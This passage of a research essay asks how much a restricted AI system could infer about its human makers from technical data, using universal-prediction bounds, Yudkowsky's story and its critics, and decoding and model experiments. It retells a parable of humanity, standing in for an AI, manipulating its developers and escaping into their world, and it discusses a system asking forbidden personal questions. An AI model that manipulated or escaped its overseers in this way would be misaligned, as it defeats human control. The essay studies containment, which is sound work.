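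An agent that only approximates the ideal predictor has a further problem, because its actions determine which predictions it relies on. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, extends the worst-case result from *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* to this setting. The total squared error is at most of the order of

$$K(\mu) + \kappa\,\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$$

where η is the average loss, in bits, that imperfect training leaves. The factor κ is the largest ratio between how often a situation occurs in use and how often it occurred in training. If training conversations included a personal question to an operator once in 1,000 cases, and the deployed agent asks one every time, κ is at least about 1,000.

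Suwandi proves that the penalties for the two kinds of rarity multiply in some environments, but not in all. If nothing the agent has seen distinguishes one environment from another, the approximation error depends on how rare the agent's actions were in training, but not on how rare the environment is.

For planning, the outlook is better. On a scale of rewards from 0 to 1, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most

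$$\delta + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}$$

where δ is the probability of reaching a situation that is more than c times as common in use as in training. With c at 1,000, η at a millionth of a bit and δ at 5 percent, the error is at most about 0.07. With η at a thousandth of a bit, the limit rises to 0.64, which is almost useless.

A model can score perfectly in training and still make wildly wrong predictions about an action that never occurred there. A planner may then choose that action because the model overestimates how well it would turn out. For example, a restricted system whose logs contain no personal questions might be badly wrong about what would happen if it asked one, and might ask one because of that error.

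### A world that contains the reasoner

The theorem also assumes that some program can compute the environment's probabilities. Chernov and colleagues say this assumption covers all current physical theories. But Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knew, was not under the same computability restrictions as statisticians.

If the assumption fails, M may still do well, because its guarantee relative to computable predictors also holds in incomputable environments, as Rathmanner and Hutter note. For example, a coin's bias could be a number that no program can compute. If the coin were nearly fair, Laplace's rule, a simple formula that estimates the bias from past tosses, would have an expected total of about nine bits of extra surprisal over a million tosses. M's expected total would be at most about nine bits plus the few needed to describe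 the rule. The total would no longer have a fixed limit, but would grow by only about half a bit each time the number of tosses doubled.

The assumption of a computable world is harder to justify when the world contains the predictor, M. M is not computable, so a world that depended on its predictions might not be computable either. For example, an operator who always did the opposite of what M predicted would make every prediction wrong.

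Treating the prediction as an action removes some of the difficulty. The operator then follows the very simple rule of contradicting whatever the system announces, and a predictor that takes its own announcements into account can learn this rule. After announcing a 0, it can internally assign a high probability to a 1.

Keeping actions separate is harder when a model learns from whole transcripts, since it then predicts its own outputs along with other people's replies. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter studied an ideal version of this in 2025, using a universal prior over complete histories of actions and observations. According to Suwandi, they found that predictions of observations derived from such a prior can lose the usual guarantees. One difficulty is that an agent that uses M to choose its actions is not computable, so the complete history may have no computable source even if the world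 outside the agent does.

Suwandi avoids this difficulty by modelling the agent's policy separately from the world's responses. Meulemans and colleagues (2026) instead study universal agents that are part of the world and predict their own actions.

A reasoner inside the world also has evidence that a detached observer lacks. It may be able to inspect its own code or time its own calculations, and both could reveal something about its makers. But some facts about humans never appear in its data. If people switch it off for good, its data end, so it never observes anything that could correct a mistaken belief about when they would do so.

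## The falling-apple dispute and experiments on inference from little data

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story about people who learn a great deal from very little data. The average IQ on their Earth is 140, and potential Einsteins are common. One night the stars begin to change, one each second, each becoming 256 times brighter or dimmer. People record the changes as binary digits. The changes stop after about a month and a half, when the record contains 4,194,304 bits.

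The digits fall into a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 bits in each cell. Neighbouring cells are similar, and the first two differ in only 7 of their 32 bits. If that is typical, a compressor using only this similarity could shorten the record by about a quarter. Each cell has four groups of eight bits, so within hours people guess that the senders' eyes have four types of colour receptor. Later analysis shows that the groups record more than surface colours.

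After years of study, two theories remain: the grid is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton. A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the picture theory. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expected.

The Earth turns out to be a simulation, and the senders are the aliens who run it. Millennia later, the grids show tentacled creatures trying to teach their viewers a word for "rock". People reconstruct how the aliens evolved, work out their psychology, persuade them to grant internet access, and then build machines in the aliens' world. To the aliens, who think far more slowly, all this takes about three days. In this parable, humanity stands for an AI system and the aliens for its developers.

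By the time the people in the story plan how to manipulate the aliens, they have watched pictures of them for millennia, so they don't learn psychology from physics alone. A restricted system would have no such pictures. Its situation is more like that of the people who had only the format of the data when they guessed at four colour receptors, which was a reasonable guess but too simple.

Yudkowsky concedes that finite data limits what anyone can deduce. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. These are informal versions of the limits in the earlier sections, but Yudkowsky argues that they are far above anything people achieve.

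### Three frames of a falling apple

In the story's most disputed passage, Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame. It might rank Newton's theory higher, but it would be directly considering general relativity. It might even guess general relativity from one frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends under its own weight.

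Three frames are the minimum for measuring an acceleration. If the apple's heights in successive frames are h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the time between frames is Δt, then

$$a \approx \frac{h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3}{\Delta t^2}$$

At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen about 5 millimetres by the second frame and 22 millimetres by the third. The numerator is then about 11 millimetres. If each pixel covers one millimetre, the frames determine the acceleration to within about 20 percent. The reasoner would know it only in pixels per frame squared, because it isn't given the size of a pixel or the duration of a frame.

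The same frames provide almost no evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's. For an apple near the Earth's surface, the two theories' predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion. Over 11 millimetres, that is about a tenth of the width of a hydrogen atom. With measurement errors of about a millimetre, the frames would provide about 10⁻¹⁶ bits of evidence. The odds between the theories would therefore be practically unchanged from the prior, as were the odds between ten fingers and eight.

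### The case against the claim

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long reply. Titotal took the passage to mean that a superintelligence would give Newton's law of gravity a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a fairly high one after a frame of an apple and a frame of grass.

titotal accepts that the first few images would teach a great deal. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, the reasoner could notice that the middle of a red patch had shifted more than its edges, and conclude that the patch was a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame would suggest that objects can accelerate. But successive frames are highly correlated, so the returns diminish quickly. Once the reasoner is confident that the apple falls with constant acceleration, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. More pixels don't necessarily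 help either, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records hardly more than a toy one.

Newton's law also says that any two masses attract each other, but a webcam can't detect the attraction between two apples. For apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, titotal calculates a pull of about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons. titotal's figure for the resulting acceleration is about ten times too small, but even at the correct value each apple would move only about a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is ten billion times as strong. A video of two apples falling side by side without drifting together would look like mild evidence against Newton.

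Watching a vast number of videos might not solve this. Averaging removes random disturbances, but two apples side by side change the airflow around them, which could push them slightly together every time. Averaging would not separate that push from gravity. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in the 1790s with a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind, and titotal points out that nobody carries out such an experiment by accident.

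Many other theories explain the fall equally well. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground could exert the same pull on everything, or objects could accelerate by nature. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. Even a reasoner that thought of such a body would have no evidence that its pull weakened with the square of the distance, because the pull hardly changes over the height of a webcam image. The bent grass is no better as evidence, because its shape depends on its density and stiffness, which are unknown.

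### Simplicity and the existence of apples

Some readers on the forum LessWrong, where titotal also posted the reply, objected that considering a hypothesis is much weaker than believing it. titotal had anticipated this objection and argued that words such as "dominant" imply deduction from evidence, not just idle invention.

In a second objection, about simplicity, titotal argued that Newton's theory takes far fewer symbols to write down than Einstein's, and that a programmer simulating a falling apple would use neither, because a constant downward acceleration looks the same. One commenter answered that titotal was confusing a short description with an easy simulation. Physicists admire the theory of the strong nuclear force for its simplicity, although nobody knows how to solve its equations in general. The central equation of general relativity also fits on one line.

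The commenter is right that the universal prior ignores running time. But it depends on the length of programs that output data, and such a program must include the equation, definitions of its symbols, and a procedure for solving it. A slow, general procedure can be short and would work for either theory, so the two programs may differ only modestly in length. A program for constant acceleration is probably still much shorter than both. If M had to predict only the apple's path, it would rely mostly on constant acceleration and predict very well without any theory of gravity.

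The best objection is that the apple's existence is itself evidence about physics. Real apples depend on chemistry, which depends on quantum mechanics, so a reasoner that compared whole universes would favour laws that can produce fruit, cameras and people to use them. titotal answered with a trick. The essay's pictures of an apple and of grass are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. Commenters replied that somebody had to write the software, so even a fake apple is evidence of a universe that contains programmers.

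This reply seems right for M, because M has to explain the whole file, and the file's shortest explanation might be the laws, address and reading rule of a universe with programmers. However, no physical computer could simulate whole universes to find out which laws allow life. Some commenters thought an advanced AI system could use shortcuts, such as looking for symmetries in simple models of the video, but nobody has shown that these would be enough.

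Yudkowsky and titotal therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. M gives every computable environment some weight, so general relativity has some probability before any frames arrive. If the theory takes 100 bits more to specify than Newton's, and the frames fit both equally well, its odds relative to Newton's are about 1 to 10³⁰. Yudkowsky could call a theory with those odds a hypothesis under consideration, while titotal could call it useless. titotal's remark that infinitely many possible worlds would remain is not a strong objection by itself, because infinitely many hypotheses can have a tiny total probability.

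titotal and Yudkowsky do disagree about whether reasoning can replace experiments. titotal maintains that observations have to suit the question, and that no amount of intelligence can make up for the wrong ones. Yudkowsky's passage suggests that a reasoner could rely mostly on mathematics and a preference for simplicity. titotal is clearly right about the force between two apples. M might need surprisingly little data to learn the laws of physics as a whole, but this doesn't tell us how much a real superintelligence would need.

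A reasoner may learn more about people than about general relativity from a webcam video. The video's three colour values per pixel suit human eyes, and its frame rate suits the speed at which people perceive motion. These clues are in the format, so they would be there even if the apple were fake. One commenter similarly inferred that the designers of a system that receives two-dimensional pictures probably live in three-dimensional space.

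### Decoding contests

In June 2022 a LessWrong member tried to test the story's premise with a contest. The organizer posted a binary file, supposedly a message from aliens, and gave the forum two weeks to work out what process had generated it. Participants worked together and solved it in two days.

The file contained 2,095 numbers of 64 bits each, or 134,080 bits. It started with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and a simple rule generated the rest. The rule takes the next two unused numbers, x and y. If either has an absolute value above 2, it adds x/2 to the end of the list and moves on by one place. Otherwise it adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x, and moves on by two. The first three steps add 0.65, then 1.05, then 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

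Participants first noticed that the file compressed to about 59 percent of its size, so it couldn't be random. Every eighth byte was nearly always one of a few values, which suggested blocks of eight bytes. Someone then read each block in the standard computer format for decimal numbers, and many simple values appeared. Others spotted that numbers often came in pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15, or were half of an earlier number. The winner used these patterns to find the rule, and wrote a script of a few hundred characters that reproduced the file exactly.

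The organizer later regretted using a standard number format because it made the contest too easy. The file also recorded every step of the calculation, whereas a real observer usually sees only a few measurements of a much larger process.

The file had nothing to do with people, but it contained a clue about its author. One participant wrote the early numbers as fractions and found that every denominator was a product of 2s and 5s. The rule's repeated halving accounts for many of the 2s. The 5s come from the author's arbitrary starting values, 1.3 and 2.1, which are round numbers only in a base divisible by five. Someone who counted in eights would more naturally have chosen a number like 1.25. The starting values were therefore evidence that the author counted in base ten, and so had ten fingers.

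A harder contest, *Challenge*, soon followed. Its author again generated a file with a short script, about as long as the solution to the first contest, and asked for a short program that would reproduce the file. The script used only whole-number arithmetic, simple logic and lists, but it took nearly ten minutes to run. The author expected the contest to show how hard it is for people to infer even fairly simple programs, and would have been shocked if anyone had solved it. As of May 2024, nobody had posted a solution in the discussion.

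The two files would be about equally easy for M, because programs of similar length generate them, but people found the second far harder. In the first file, each number depended on two earlier ones in a simple way, so a solver could discover part of the rule and check it immediately. The second script probably carried out billions of steps, and the file may show few traces of them. These are only two puzzles, but they illustrate that a program's length is a poor guide to how hard the program is to find.

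Another forum member disguised a photograph of a bismuth crystal as a transmission from an alien sensor. The disguise included seven-bit groups with a check digit in each, 24-bit brightness values, one colour per pixel and artificial noise. One participant saw a recognizable picture while still grouping the bits incorrectly, and then worked out the whole format. The participant estimated that the file would compress to about 742,000 bytes, and that 465,000 of these, nearly two-thirds, would be noise containing no information about the crystal. The rest came from a general-purpose compressor that did not represent the crystal as a solid object.

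The participant also found faint square patterns like those JPEG compression leaves in photographs, and estimated the original image's size. The person who made the puzzle had not known that the source was a JPEG. Designers of a restricted system could similarly leave clues in their data without noticing.

Solvers relied on a lot of human knowledge. They recognized number formats, camera filters and JPEG patterns because they had seen them before, and they knew that another person had made each puzzle. A mind without this background might have taken far longer. But a restricted system trained on engineering data would also know about number formats and image compression, so it might have many of the same advantages.

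### Whether models find the laws behind their data

In a 2008 comment on *That Alien Message*, a reader asked for a proof of concept and suggested building a working approximation of an ideal agent, showing it three frames of a ball and seeing whether it derived modern physics. Yudkowsky replied that if anyone had an AI system capable of this, either they had already made it safe or humanity was doomed. Researchers have since tried far more modest tests on neural networks.

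Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits learns Newton's law of gravity. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). Its predictions of planets' next positions in new systems accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation.

The researchers then studied how the model generalized from small amounts of new data. In Newton's theory, the motion of a solar system depends only on the masses, relative positions and velocities of its bodies. A model that had learned this should give similar answers for systems that are similar in these properties. The researchers trained copies of the model on 100 datasets, each with 100 examples of a quantity that depended only on these properties. The copies often gave different answers for nearly identical systems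 and similar answers for very different ones.

In a more direct test, the researchers gave the model 1 percent of the true forces on the planets along their orbits in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law behind its predictions. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were absurd. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, so it did not depend on distance. When the program was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

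This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee knowledge of the underlying law, but the test was hard in one respect. The simulated planets didn't pull on each other, so each followed a fixed ellipse. Kepler's rules predict such orbits as well as Newton's law does, and the training data gave no reason, apart from simplicity, to prefer Newton's law. The force on a planet also depends on its mass, which can barely be inferred from its orbit, so the researchers included two true forces from each test orbit in the training data.

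In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that small design changes determine what such a model learns. The original network treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead represented coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up when a model predicted many steps ahead.

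Their models still didn't use Newton's law if they could see a long stretch of the orbit. With 100 past positions available, a model's internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When the researchers let a model see only the last two positions, this reversed. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score for the force rose from about 0.9 to 0.999, and the score for the ellipse fell from 0.998 to about 0.9. Two positions, r₁ and r₂, are enough to predict a third if the model can calculate the acceleration:

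$$r_3 \approx 2r_2 - r_1 + a\,\Delta t^2$$

This reverses the calculation for the falling apple. The models that used ellipses made more accurate long-range predictions, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. The researchers had to restrict the model's input, which made it less accurate, before it represented the force precisely. They also had to know in advance to look for force. An auditor checking whether a restricted system had inferred something about people would have the same problem, and might not know which facts to test for.

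Vafa and colleagues found a different kind of shortcut in models of the board game Othello. The models nearly always predicted legal moves. But when the researchers trained one of them further to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal next moves as the real one. The model had apparently kept just enough information to do its original task.

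### Scattered hints and missing subjects

Other experiments have found that language models can combine hints scattered across their training data. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. The models could often say that the city was Paris, and they could answer other questions about it without working through the distances in writing.

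In principle, this takes little data. Distances to two cities leave at most two possible locations, and a third distance usually determines which is correct. If the candidates are 10,000 known cities, picking one out takes only about 13 bits. The model had already learned about Paris in its original training, so it only had to identify a familiar city. A restricted system would have no existing description of humans to identify. Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated hidden facts.

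A later experiment bears more directly on what technical data reveal about their authors. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to use outdated bird names. In unrelated conversations, it then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Although the names themselves contained no history, the model had evidently connected them with the period when people used them. This model too had already been trained on a vast amount of text about people. The result is therefore a warning about restricted systems that start from an ordinary language model, but weaker evidence about systems trained only on technical data.

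Experiments with filtered training data test whether a model can do without such background. Also in 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed material relevant to biological weapons. The models showed little knowledge of the removed material, even though their training data included a great deal of other science. Further training on up to 300 million tokens did not easily restore the knowledge. The filtered model in *DETER* needed far fewer tokens to catch up on medical text, though the subjects and measures were very different. When O'Brien's team supplied the missing information in the prompt, the models could still use it.

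These results suggest that models of this size don't automatically reconstruct a subject from related subjects. They are much weaker evidence about stronger systems that can reason at length.

Some researchers have restricted training data by date instead of by subject. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes a project by Michael Hla, who trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text to find out whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics by itself. This design is the reverse of what our question needs, because the model read novels and letters but no modern physics. A failure would also be weak evidence about larger models, which are much better at physics in general.

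In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind expects language models to fail at discoveries of this kind. The main example is general relativity. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too little data to find the theory by looking for patterns, so he needed an intuitive leap to new axioms, and that language models have no mechanism for making one. This is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's view. M needs no such leap, because general relativity is among its hypotheses from the start. A real system has to find the hypothesis first, and Zahavy's argument is about whether current training methods enable it to do so.

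Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose a more systematic version of the experiment. An expert committee would choose a historical breakthrough without telling the developers, then give the AI system all the knowledge available before the breakthrough and nothing from afterwards. The system would pass if it made the breakthrough itself.

The same design would work for testing restricted systems. Researchers could train a strong model only on technical data, give it plenty of time to reason, and ask how many fingers the people who wrote the data have, what they can hear and when they sleep. None of the experiments above did this. The models that learned orbits and board games had data that contained nothing about its authors' habits, and the language models had all been trained on ordinary human writing. Preparing the data would be the hardest part, because one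 overlooked sentence about hands could reveal the answer.
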